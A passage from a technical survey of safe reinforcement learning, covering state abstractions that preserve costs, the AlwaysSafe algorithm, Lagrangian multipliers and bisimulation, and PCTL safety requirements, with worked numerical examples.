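Simão and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem that has two variables, x and y. Whatever the agent does first, x changes from 0 to 1, and y becomes 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The agent then chooses between two actions. Action a has a cost of 1 and earns a reward of 1 if y = 0, while action b has no cost and earns a reward of 1 if y = 1. Otherwise, the actions earn nothing. The cost depends on x and the action but not on y, so the abstraction drops y.

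With p = 0.9 and a budget of 0.1, the values in their experiments, an agent that sees y should always choose b when y = 1, which adds 0.1 to the expected reward at no cost. When y = 0, it should choose a with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which uses the whole budget and adds another 0.1. The constrained optimum is therefore 0.2.

A policy on the blocks must choose a with the same probability q whatever y is. Its cost is q, so q can be at most 0.1. Its return is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which is 0.18 at q = 0.1. The policy stays within the budget but loses a tenth of the achievable return, because it ignores a variable that only the reward depends on.

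The policy that sees y, however, can exceed the budget when the agent has to learn p. Suppose the data so far show only that p lies between 0.8 and 1. To encourage exploration, many learning algorithms plan optimistically, assuming the most favourable dynamics that fit the data. Here the favourable value is 0.8, since the costly case y = 0 is then rarer. The planner therefore allows a with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 when y = 0. Since p is actually 0.9, the true cost is 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, which exceeds the budget. The abstract policy's cost is q for every value of p, so a wrong estimate of p can't push it over the budget.

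### Planning on both levels at once

*AlwaysSafe* combines the two policies in one linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. The program's main variables are occupancies. The ground occupancy y_t(s,a) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a, and the abstract occupancy z_t(B,a) is the same for block B. Three constraints connect them to each other and to the budget b:

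z_t(B,a) = Σ_{s in B} y_t(s,a)
Σ_a z_t(B,a) = Σ_{A,a} P(B|A,a) · z_{t−1}(A,a)
Σ_{t,B,a} C(B,a) · z_t(B,a) ≤ b

The first constraint makes each abstract occupancy the sum of the ground occupancies in its block. The second makes the flow between blocks follow the abstract model, which the agent knows from the start. The third limits the cost. The program maximises the estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. It also optimises over the ground transition probabilities, which must stay within confidence intervals around their estimates.

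If the agent knew the ground dynamics, the second constraint would be redundant. While the agent is still learning them, this constraint prevents the planner from assuming ground dynamics that contradict the safety model.

Dividing y_t(s,a) by its sum over actions gives the ground policy, and doing the same with z_t(B,a) gives the abstract policy. The abstract policy is safe because z obeys the exact flow equations of the abstract model, so the cost in the third constraint is the abstract policy's true cost. It may not be the best policy on the blocks, because the program chooses z to fit a good ground policy. With p = 0.4 in the two-variable problem, the best block policy never chooses a and earns 0.6, while the program's abstract policy chooses a with probability 0.1 and earns 0.58.

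#### The safety test and the tightened budget

Another linear program determines whether the agent runs the ground policy or falls back on the abstract one. It computes the highest cost the ground policy could have under any dynamics within the confidence intervals, and the agent runs the ground policy only if that cost is within the budget.

This test can be too strict. In the two-variable problem, if p lies within e of its estimate p̂, the ground policy's highest possible cost is b(p̂ + e)/(p̂ − e). This exceeds b whenever e is above 0, so the ground policy fails the test until the agent knows p exactly.

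Simão and colleagues therefore plan with a smaller budget, βb, but still test the result against b. They start with β = 1. After each failed test, they reduce β by the relative excess times a step size α and plan again. If β becomes so small that no policy can meet the reduced budget, the agent runs the abstract policy.

With p between 0.8 and 1 and α = 0.5, as in their experiments, β goes from 1 to 0.875, 0.828, 0.811 and so on, approaching 0.8 but never reaching it, so an implementation needs a small tolerance to stop. The ground policy for β = 0.8 chooses action a with probability 0.1 when y = 0. Its true cost is 0.09 and its return is 0.19, already higher than the abstract policy's return of 0.18.

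Simão and colleagues prove that all three versions (always abstract, tested, and tested with a tightened budget) keep the expected cost within budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ bounds the chance that the true dynamics lie outside the confidence intervals. The abstract policy doesn't depend on these intervals. No theorem shows that any version reaches the constrained optimum, so the evidence for that comes from experiments.

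### What happened in the experiments

Simão and colleagues tested the algorithm on three small problems and averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Problem | Budget | Steps per episode | Episodes | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states, "stay" or "move" | 3 | 6 | 100 | All states in one block |
| Two variables, p = 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 5,000 | Drops y |
| Cliff walking on a 4 × 6 grid | 2 | 15 | 5,000 | Merges nothing |

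All versions of *AlwaysSafe* stayed within the cost budget in all three problems. The main comparison was OptCMDP, an optimistic algorithm by Efroni and colleagues that learns the dynamics without a safety model. In the three-state problem, OptCMDP collected more reward than the constrained optimum by exceeding the cost budget.

In the same problem, the version with a tightened budget was the only version of *AlwaysSafe* to reach the constrained optimum. An agent that always ran the ground policy, without a test, also reached it and happened to stay within budget, but it exceeded the budget in the two-variable problem. The version with the test never switched from the abstract policy, as the formula above predicts. Planning for 90% of the budget let it switch to the ground policy after about 500 episodes, but limited its reward to at most 0.19, below the 0.2 that the version with a tightened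 budget reached safely.

In the cliff problem, each move earns −1, a fall earns −100, and walking near the cliff has a cost. OptCMDP exceeded the cost budget for hundreds of episodes, while *AlwaysSafe* never did and lost less reward while learning. But both coordinates affect the cost, so the abstraction was the identity and the abstract safety model contained the complete dynamics. OptCMDP had to learn those dynamics, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of knowing them in advance.

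The experiments also used narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires. The proof for the tested and tightened versions doesn't strictly cover these runs, although the proof for the abstract policy does.

Simão's thesis adds a taxi problem with a budget of 0. The taxi drives on a 2 × 2 grid, and running out of fuel costs 1. The abstraction drops the passenger's location and destination. The abstract policy never ran out of fuel but wasn't optimal, as expected of a policy that ignores where the passenger is. A budget of 0 leaves no room for tightening, so the thesis compares only the abstract policy with an untested ground policy, which solved the task after exceeding the budget in early episodes. The method is therefore least useful when the harm must never happen.

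The tightened version found the optimum without exceeding a budget of 0.5 in a 20-stage chain that requires more exploration. The thesis also sets a lower limit on β, below which the agent falls back on the abstract policy. This limit doesn't affect safety, but it can reduce the reward lost early on, when the only ground policies that pass the test are very cautious. Limits between 0.7 and 0.9 worked best in the three-state problem, while any limit from 0 to 0.8 did well in the two-variable problem. The thesis leaves open how to choose the limit in advance.

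### Where the safety model comes from

All these guarantees assume that someone gives the agent a correct abstract model, including the costs and the probabilities of moving between blocks. Simão and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable because experts often understand the safety side of a task better than the rest of it, and because nobody should deploy a learning system without that understanding.

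The algorithm can't correct the model if the experts are wrong. Suppose they believe that action a costs 0.5 in the two-variable problem, when it actually costs 1. The abstract policy then chooses a with probability 0.2, for a true cost of 0.2, twice the budget. The safety test uses the same costs, so it wouldn't detect the error. More data wouldn't help, because the agent uses it to update its estimates of the ground dynamics and rewards but never revises the abstract model. Simão and colleagues expect their method to be useful with a partly known safety model, but they leave approximate models to future work.

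Later work from the same group, *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), removes part of this assumption. It trains a "guide" policy in a laboratory or simulator, where accidents are acceptable. The guide receives the cost signal but no reward for the eventual task, and learns to explore widely while staying within a cost budget. A map from real states to simulator states then lets the guide act in the real world. A second policy, the "student", sees the full state and learns the task, imitating the guide while the student is still unreliable.

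The map is a state abstraction, and Yang and colleagues assume that merged states have the same cost Q-value for every action and every policy. They prove that the guide's expected cost is the same in the simulator and the real world, so a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real world if the real budget is at least as large as the simulator's. Like the all-policies version of Qπ-irrelevance, this assumption is stricter than necessary, because the proof still works if the condition holds only for block policies. Every cost-model-irrelevant abstraction satisfies this weaker condition.

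The guide doesn't need a hand-written safety model, but the designers still have to supply a map that keeps everything the cost depends on. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that must reach a goal while avoiding a threat. The guide needs only the positions of the agent and the threat, while the student also needs the goal. As in *AlwaysSafe*, a policy that observes only the safety variables can keep the agent safe but can't do the task.

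*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a method that learns the abstraction from the states an agent has explored. It looks for a small set of conditions that separates safe states from unsafe ones. The abstraction may treat a safe state as unsafe, but it must never treat an explored unsafe state as safe. An unsafe state the agent hasn't visited may still share a block with safe ones.

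### Requiring both reward and cost to match

A designer who wants to run the abstract policy itself without losing return needs the stricter condition, reward-and-cost bisimulation. It merges two states only if they have the same R(s,a), C(s,a) and P(B|s,a) for every action a and every block B. Reward and cost must match separately because two states can have the same R − C but different rewards and costs.

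This class preserves the constrained optimum for every budget. To prove it, take any ground policy with occupancies y_t(s,a), and let z_t(B,a) be their sum over the states in block B. The probability of being in block B one step later is

Σ_a z_{t+1}(B,a) = Σ_{s,a} y_t(s,a) · P(B|s,a) = Σ_{A,a} z_t(A,a) · P(B|A,a)

The second equality holds because P(B|s,a) is the same for every state s in A. So z obeys the flow equations of the abstract model, and it is the occupancy of the block policy

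π(a|B,t) = z_t(B,a) / Σ_a′ z_t(B,a′)

In a block that the ground policy never visits, the block policy can do anything. Rewards and costs are also constant on blocks, which gives

Σ_{t,s,a} y_t(s,a) · R(s,a) = Σ_{t,B,a} z_t(B,a) · R(B,a)

and the same equation with C in place of R. The block policy therefore has the same return and the same cost in the abstract model as the original policy has in the ground problem. By the backward induction, applied once to reward and once to cost, it also has them when it runs in the ground problem. If the original policy is the best one within the budget, the block policy is equally good. The proof works for several budgets at once, and for discounted totals if we multiply each step's occupancies by the discount.

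Under cost-model irrelevance alone, averaging a ground policy over the abstraction's blocks preserves its cost but may change its return. In the two-variable problem, averaging reduced the return from 0.2 to 0.18.

The proof covers the expected total cost, but not the distribution of costs. Suppose a robot passes two people in each run, driving fast past either one has a cost of 1, and the walls are red in half of the runs and blue in the rest. A policy that drives fast exactly when the walls are red has an expected cost of 1 and drives fast past at least one person in half of the runs. The abstraction drops wall colour because it is irrelevant. Averaged over wall colour, the policy drives fast half of the time, independently for each person. Its expected cost is still 1, but it drives fast past at least one person in three quarters of the runs. If the budget is meant to limit the probability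 of at least one such event, the state must record whether one has already happened, and only the first should have a cost.

#### Why separate partitions are not enough

An abstraction can lose the constrained optimum if it is built by finding one partition for reward and another for cost, then merging two states whenever both partitions merge them.

Suppose a courier robot starts at one of two depots, A and B, with equal probability. It can leave and earn a reward of 0.3, or pick up a sealed parcel, look inside and then deliver or discard it. Delivering a valuable parcel earns a reward of 1, and delivering a hazardous one incurs a cost of 1. At depot A, half of the parcels are both valuable and hazardous, and the rest are neither. At depot B, half are valuable and harmless, and the rest are worthless and hazardous.

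Half of the parcels at each depot are valuable, so a partition based on reward can merge the depots. Half of the parcels at each depot are hazardous, so a partition based on cost can merge the depots as well. But with a budget of 0, the parcels at depot A are worth nothing, while those at depot B are worth 0.5 on average. The robot should leave depot A and pick up a parcel at depot B, for an average return of 0.4. If it has to treat the depots alike, the best it can do is leave both, for an average return of 0.3.

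Reward-and-cost bisimulation puts the depots in different blocks because it uses a single partition. Parcels that are both valuable and hazardous have their own block, and the depots transition to this block with different probabilities.

### Finding the partition by splitting blocks

In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997), Dean and Givan give an algorithm that finds such partitions. It starts from any initial partition and looks for an unstable block, one whose states have different probabilities of moving into some block under some action. It splits the unstable block into groups of states that share the same probability, and repeats until every block is stable. They prove that each initial partition has a unique coarsest stable refinement and that the algorithm finds it.

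The algorithm starts from blocks of states with equal rewards and produces the coarsest model-irrelevance abstraction. Because the theorem allows any initial partition, we can add costs without changing the algorithm. Starting from blocks of states with equal costs gives the coarsest cost-model-irrelevant abstraction, and starting from blocks with equal rewards and equal costs gives the coarsest reward-and-cost bisimulation.

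Suppose there are seven states: three corridors (K, W and a second clear corridor K′), a door in front of each, and an end state where every run finishes. Going through a door has no reward or cost. If we start from rewards alone, the doors, the corridors and the end state form three blocks. All three are stable, so the algorithm stops at once with K and W merged.

If we start from rewards and costs, W has its own block. The block of doors is then unstable, because the door to W leads into W's block with probability 1 and the other doors lead there with probability 0. The algorithm splits off the door to W, and the result is stable. It has five blocks; K and K′ are still merged, and so are their doors.

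The number of splits grows at most linearly with the number of blocks in the final partition, and the number of stability checks at most quadratically. But each operation can be slow when variables describe the states and there are too many states to list. Dean and Givan show that if logical formulas describe the blocks, finding the coarsest partition is then NP-hard even when that partition has a short description, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They also describe a method that takes less computation and only decides which variables to keep. Simão and colleagues' construction does the same for the cost. Both methods can keep distinctions that a more flexible partition would drop.

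*Symblicit algorithms for optimal strategy synthesis in monotonic Markov decision processes* (2014) applies a similar splitting procedure, starting from groups of states with equal cost, to the Markov chain produced by fixing one policy. The partition is therefore reliable only for that policy, and the algorithm computes a new partition when the policy changes.

### How the number of blocks grows

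Adding a cost to the definition can only split blocks further. A cost that can be computed from the reward causes no splits, and a second cost that depends on the same variables as the first may cause few. Unrelated hazards can cause many. Suppose a robot's reward requires n blocks, and there are k possible hazards, each with its own cost and each either present or absent for the whole run. The robot may need to distinguish every combination of hazards, which gives up to n · 2^k blocks, so ten hazards could multiply the size of the model by 1,024.

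Cost-model irrelevance can avoid part of this growth. If each of ten hazards has its own abstraction, each abstraction might need only two blocks, for a total of 20. Simão and colleagues note that their results extend to several costs, and their linear program could include a separate set of abstract occupancies for each cost. The abstract policy that the agent falls back on is harder to replace because it has to meet all ten budgets at once, and a policy built on one hazard's abstraction guarantees only that hazard's budget.

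*Cost Preserving Bisimulations for Probabilistic Automata* (2014) also covers models with several costs and includes a looser relation in which one model's costs are an upper bound on another's. An upper bound is enough to guarantee that a policy stays within budget. In the merged corridor, giving "fast" the higher of its two costs has the same effect as putting all the weight on W. The robot stays within budget but gives up some return.

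Exact conditions also make a partition fragile. If a person steps out with probability 0.100 in one corridor and 0.101 in another, the two can't share a block. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that slight numerical differences can produce very different partitions, a serious problem when the numbers are estimates. Dean et al., in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, let probabilities within a block differ by up to ε, which reduces the number of blocks but makes the solution less accurate. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding the smallest model within a given tolerance is NP-hard even when the MDP is written out in full as a table, although checking whether two MDPs are exactly equivalent takes polynomial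 time.

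## Is it enough to subtract the cost from the reward?

Reward-and-cost bisimulation compares reward and cost separately, but many algorithms for constrained problems subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and train on the result, which turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP. A state abstraction built on this combined signal preserves both reward and cost for most multiples. It can fail at particular multiples, though, and the standard way of choosing the multiple can lead to one of them.

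### The Lagrangian method

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Lagrangian relaxation as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy. The method replaces the budget with a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

L(π,λ) = V_R − λ · (V_C − b)

For a fixed λ, the term λb is a constant, so this is an ordinary MDP with reward R − λC. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the policy's cost with the budget and changes the price by a step of size η:

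λ ← max(0, λ + η · (V_C − b))

In the corridor problem, the robot meets K (clear) and W (with a person in it) equally often, drives fast with probability x in K and y in W, and has a budget of 0.1. Then

L = 0.8 + 0.1λ + 0.1x + (0.1 − 0.5λ) · y

The best x is always 1. If λ is below 0.2, the best y is also 1 and the cost is 0.5, so λ rises. If λ is above 0.2, the best y is 0 and the cost is 0, so λ falls. The updates therefore push λ towards 0.2, the multiplier at which the budget binds.

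Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, call the method a popular baseline because it is simple and effective. They cite a comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did at least as well as a more complicated method with near-guarantees at every update.

If the harm must never happen, a fixed penalty can be enough. With a budget of 0, any λ above 0.2 gives the corridor's constrained optimum of 0.9. A large enough λ also gives the constrained optimum in any finite problem where costs are never negative and some policy has zero cost. For positive budgets, a fixed λ is less reliable. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned simulator, argues that the result depends on a hand-picked weight and that a path with enough reward can stay attractive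 even when it exceeds the budget.

### Which states the combined signal merges

Bisimulation on R − λC separates K from W for every positive λ, because "fast" is worth 1 in K and 1 − λ in W. None of the reward-based classes is guaranteed to separate them.

Two states with different costs for an action can look alike under that action only if a difference in reward exactly offsets the difference in cost:

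R(s₁,a) − R(s₂,a) = λ · (C(s₁,a) − C(s₂,a))

If two states have different costs for a given action, at most one λ satisfies this equation. A finite MDP therefore has only finitely many values of λ at which a cancellation can occur. At every other λ, bisimulation on R − λC is the same condition as reward-and-cost bisimulation. A λ picked at random from an interval would almost surely avoid the values where cancellation can occur.

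But the Lagrangian method doesn't pick λ at random. Suppose there are also two corridors, Y and Z. In Y, driving fast and driving slowly both earn 0.8 at no cost. In Z, driving fast earns 0.8 at no cost, while driving slowly earns a reward of 1 because the robot can scan the shelves, but incurs a cost of 1 because it blocks a fire exit.

| Corridor | Fast: reward, cost | Slow: reward, cost | Fast: R − 0.2C | Slow: R − 0.2C |
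|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| W | 1, 1 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.8, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

At λ = 0.2, bisimulation on the combined reward merges W with Y, although "fast" costs 1 in W and 0 in Y. By the earlier induction, the abstraction preserves V_R − 0.2V_C for every block policy, from every ground state. It preserves neither V_R nor V_C, but their errors cancel in the combined value. If the engineers' logs contain too few visits to W, the abstract model again underestimates the cost of "fast" but still predicts the combined value exactly.

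This merge preserves the constrained optimum, because the robot's speed in Y doesn't matter and a block policy can use whatever mix of speeds suits W. But merging W with Z can make a budget of 0.1 impossible to meet. Suppose the robot meets these two corridors equally often. Before the merge, it can avoid all cost by driving slowly in W and fast in Z. After the merge, it must drive fast with the same probability q in both, so its expected cost is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 for every q. The binding multiplier in this problem is also 0.2, since each extra unit of cost adds 0.2 to the reward in either corridor.

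Scaling the reward instead of subtracting from it leads to a similar loss. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) multiplies the reward by a weight that is 1 when the estimated total cost is 0, falls to 0 when the total reaches the budget, and turns negative beyond that. If a state's reward is 0, the product is 0 whatever the cost, so an abstraction built on the product could merge a harmless dead end with a costly one. The paper's algorithm also learns the expected future cost separately.

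### Ties at the binding multiplier

In W, "fast" and "slow" are worth the same at λ = 0.2, so every mix of the two scores 0.8. But the policy's expected cost ranges from 0, if it never drives fast in W, to 0.5, if it always does. L equals the constrained optimum, 0.92, for every y, so maximising L gives no reason to choose y = 0.2 over y = 1.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why such ties are unavoidable. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. If only a randomised policy solves the constrained problem, then at the right multiplier that policy must tie with a deterministic one that doesn't solve the problem. The post compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but a player who always chooses rock gives the opponent a reason to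 switch to paper. Similarly, if the robot in the corridor settles on y = 1, the algorithm raises λ.

Plotting each policy's return against its cost shows where the multiplier comes from. The best trade-offs form the Pareto front, where neither quantity can be improved without worsening the other. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves for long-run averages that the front consists of flat pieces with deterministic policies at the corners, and that the policies at neighbouring corners differ in one state. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) describes a similar geometry. The corridor's front has two corners, one with a cost of 0 and a return of 0.9, the other with a cost of 0.5 and a return of 1, and their policies differ only in W. The slope between them is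 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which is the binding multiplier. A budget that falls between two corners always leads to a tie of this kind.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which all policies tie. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The agent solves the problem if it always chooses between its two available actions with equal probability, because it then spends a third of its time in each place.

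Now suppose each step at the base earns a reward of 1 and each step in a region earns that region's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half of its time there. If either exceeds 1, the agent stays forever in the region with the higher multiplier. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constrained learning can solve problems that no fixed weighting of rewards can. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) similarly conclude in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that a fixed reward function can't express a broader family of problems, which includes CMDPs.

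This is consistent with *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), which proves that, for a sufficiently general class of policies, the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value. Both results hold in the corridor, where the Lagrangian gives the right value, 0.92, and the right policy is among its maximisers, but so are policies whose cost is five times the budget.

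A designer could get around the tie by mixing the two corner policies, running the fast one a fifth of the time. But to work out that fraction, the designer needs to know the policies' costs, 0.5 and 0, and an abstraction built on R − 0.2C isn't guaranteed to preserve either one.

### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by letting the policy depend on λ as well as the ordinary state. During training, the agent samples many values of λ and learns the best policy for each. After training, it keeps updating λ from the costs it incurs and switches policies accordingly.

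In the corridor, the robot always drives fast in W while λ is below 0.2. Its cost then averages 0.5, so λ rises by an average of 0.4η per run. While λ is above 0.2, the cost is 0 and λ falls by 0.1η per run. The robot therefore drives fast in W in about one run in five. This gives the optimal average return of 0.92, although neither policy it switches between is optimal.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages satisfy every constraint with probability one. The expected average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far one step's constraint signal can be from its target. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular period, so the robot may exceed its budget for many runs before λ rises enough to correct it. The theorem also assumes that some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the budget, which is impossible if the budget is 0 and costs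 are never negative.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a memory of past shortfalls. Other methods store the accumulated cost directly. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the state and penalises the reward once that cost breaks the constraint. This method also handles limits on the probability of exceeding a cost threshold. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) tracks similar information but keeps the penalty bounded.

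A running total of the cost changes which states bisimulation can merge, because the cost now affects the transitions. Driving fast adds 1 to the total in W and nothing in Y. If that difference can still affect a later reward, W and Y no longer lead to the same blocks, so bisimulation on the enlarged problem keeps them separate.

### Two multipliers recover both signals

A designer can also prevent cancellation without enlarging the state, by requiring the abstraction to work for two multipliers. Suppose the same partition is a bisimulation for R − λ₁C and for R − λ₂C, with λ₁ ≠ λ₂. Take any two states in the same block and any action, and let ΔR and ΔC be the differences in reward and cost between the states. Then

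ΔR − λ₁ · ΔC = 0
ΔR − λ₂ · ΔC = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (λ₂ − λ₁) · ΔC = 0. Since the multipliers differ, ΔC is 0, and either equation then gives ΔR = 0. The condition on transitions between blocks doesn't contain λ, so it still holds. The partition is therefore a reward-and-cost bisimulation and preserves the constrained optimum for every budget. Conversely, every reward-and-cost bisimulation is also a bisimulation for the reward R − λC, whatever the value of λ.

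In the corridors, matching the penalised reward at λ = 0.1 as well as at λ = 0.2 is enough to separate W, Y and Z. At λ = 0.1, "fast" is worth 0.9 in W and 0.8 in Y and Z, while "slow" is worth 0.8 in Y and 0.9 in Z. One of the two multipliers can be 0, so matching the plain reward and one penalised reward is also enough. With m costs, the same argument requires m + 1 sets of multipliers whose differences span m dimensions.

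The proof requires a single partition that works for both multipliers. Finding a partition for each multiplier and then merging the states that both partitions merge can fail, for the same reason it can fail with separate partitions for reward and cost.

### Training an encoder while the multiplier moves

In deep reinforcement learning, the abstraction is usually an encoder trained alongside the policy. If the encoder's target is R − λC, every update of λ changes the target. The bisimulation distance between K and W is λ, because the value of "fast" differs by λ between them. Many implementations start at λ = 0, where this distance is zero, so the encoder isn't trained to separate the two corridors until the policy has exceeded its cost limit and λ has risen.

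Allen and colleagues point out that a bisimulation metric and the representation both have to be updated during learning. Relearning the policy alone can take a long time. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained a policy and multipliers together on the base-and-regions problem, one multiplier passed the switching point after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. The delay could be longer if an encoder also had to relearn which states differ.

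The multiplier λ can also oscillate. Stooke and colleagues show a simulated robot task in which both λ and the cost oscillated throughout training. The usual update adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising until the cost has fallen back to the limit, and by then λ is too high. Stooke and colleagues damp the oscillations by adding terms for the size of the current violation and for its trend. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the instability to the objective, which is linear in λ for a fixed policy, so the best λ is at one extreme of its range even when cost estimates are exact. According to *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), oscillations in λ can cause large fluctuations in the action distribution that a policy is trained to match.

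Swings in λ affect an encoder most near the value where the reward and cost differences cancel. The distance between W and Y is |0.2 − λ|. If λ swings between 0.1 and 0.3, this distance never exceeds 0.1, although the costs of "fast" differ by 1. An encoder with limited capacity might well fail to encode such a small distance.

A moving multiplier could in principle help, because it supplies the second value that the proof needs. But the network that predicts the combined reward from the encoder's output must also receive λ as an input. Otherwise, it learns an average over the values of λ. If λ is 0.1 half of the time and 0.3 the other half, the average combined reward of "fast" in W is 0.8, the same as in Y, so the differences in reward and cost cancel again.

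Many implementations already separate reward from cost at a later stage. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains one critic, a network that estimates a value function, for the reward and another for each cost, so adjusting λ doesn't suddenly change the scale of what each critic has to learn. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) also trains the representation on its own objective, then feeds it to separate reward and cost critics. Both designs still use a Lagrangian update for the policy, so a designer can keep this simple training rule without building the abstraction on R − λC.

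### Abstractions with vector-valued rewards

Research on multi-objective MDPs treats reward and cost as two entries of a vector and looks for the whole Pareto front. In *CHiPS*, Hentges, Budd and colleagues describe their planner as one of very few multi-objective algorithms that use abstraction. It plans for robots that must trade the value of their work against the time it takes, such as an underwater vehicle that collects data from sensor beacons. The planner groups nearby locations into clusters and computes the Pareto-optimal policies within each cluster. Each policy becomes a single action in a smaller high-level model, which stores the policy's expected reward and expected cost separately.

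Hentges and colleagues sketch a proof that any high-level policy has the same reward and cost in the high-level model as in the full model. The high-level model may still lack actions that the best overall policies need, so it preserves cost values but, unlike cost-model irrelevance, not necessarily the constrained optimum. A planner that stored only R − λC for each action would have to fix the trade-off between reward and cost before determining what the rest of the mission required.

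For learned abstractions, Delgrange, Reymond and colleagues (2023), in *WAE-PCN*, extend an earlier single-objective guarantee to vectors. Their method, which they present as preliminary work, trains an encoder together with a small latent model that predicts every entry of the reward vector. Let L_R be the average prediction error summed over the N entries, L_P the average error in the predicted transitions, and K_V the largest possible size of any entry's discounted total. For a policy defined on latent states, the average error in the values, again summed over the entries, is at most

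(L_R + γ · N · K_V · L_P) / (1 − γ)

If one entry is the cost, the bound covers the cost value too, and both values become exact when the two losses reach zero.

The vector loss also detects the merge of W and Y. Averaging the two corridors gives "fast" a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.5. In each corridor, the prediction is off by 0.1 in reward and 0.5 in cost, for a total error of 0.6, but the error in R − 0.2C is 0.

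The bound is an average that weights each state by how often the policy visits it. For two particular states that share a latent state, Delgrange and colleagues multiply the bound by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the long-run share of time the policy spends in s. If one of those states is the corridor with the person, and the robot spends a thousandth of its time there, that factor is more than 1,000.

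## Which abstractions preserve the probability of reaching an unsafe state?

The guarantees so far concern expected costs, but two states with the same expected cost can have very different risks. Suppose a robot pushes a crate past a glass wall. In room M, pushing always scratches the glass, at a cost of 0.1. In room N, pushing shatters the glass one time in ten, at a cost of 1, and otherwise does no damage. In both rooms, the run ends after the push. The expected cost C(s,push) is 0.1 in both, so cost-model irrelevance may merge them, and so may reward-and-cost bisimulation if the rewards are equal. But the probability of shattered glass is 0 in M and 0.1 in N.

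A budget on the expected cost gives some protection against serious violations. If costs are never negative and there is no discounting, Markov's inequality implies that the total cost reaches 1 with probability at most V_C. A policy with a cost value of 0.1 therefore shatters the glass with probability at most 0.1. This limit is exact in N but far too high in M. So an abstraction that preserves cost values gives an upper limit on the probability of a serious violation, but not the probability itself.

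### Labels in place of costs

Label-preserving bisimulation uses safety labels where the earlier definitions used costs. If L(s) is the set of labels on state s, an abstraction may merge s₁ and s₂ only if

L(s₁) = L(s₂) and P(B|s₁,a) = P(B|s₂,a)

for every action a and every block B.

This helps only if the unsafe event is a state. In the glass example, the designer gives "glass shattered" its own state, labelled "unsafe". Pushing leads to that state's block with probability 0.1 from N and 0 from M, so the two rooms can't share a block. In the corridor problem, driving fast past the person in W must likewise lead to a labelled state, not to the end state that every other action leads to.

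Dean and Givan's splitting algorithm finds the coarsest abstraction of this kind if it starts from blocks of states with equal labels. The resulting abstraction may group states with different rewards. A designer who wants the best return subject to a limit on the probability of harm must start from blocks of states with equal labels and equal rewards.

### Requirements written in PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a language for requirements about the probabilities of paths. It describes paths with three operators:

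- X φ ("next") means that φ holds in the next state.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") means that the path reaches a state where φ₂ holds, and that φ₁ holds in every state before it.
- φ₁ U^≤n φ₂ ("bounded until") means the same, but within n steps.

The shorthand ◊φ means "eventually φ" and places no condition on the earlier states. A state formula bounds the probability of paths that satisfy such a condition. For example, P≤0.1(◊unsafe) limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to 0.1, and P≥0.95(¬unsafe U goal) requires a probability of at least 0.95 of reaching the goal without passing through an unsafe state. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*, write constraints this way for teams of agents that collect flags under security cameras. One constraint requires the first agent's probability of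 capture to stay below 0.15.

In the standard semantics, a probability limit must hold under every policy, so P≤0.1(◊unsafe) is true in a state only if no policy has more than a 10% chance of reaching an unsafe state from there. The formula ¬P>0.1(◊unsafe) means that at least one policy stays within this limit, because it is the negation of the claim that every policy exceeds 0.1.

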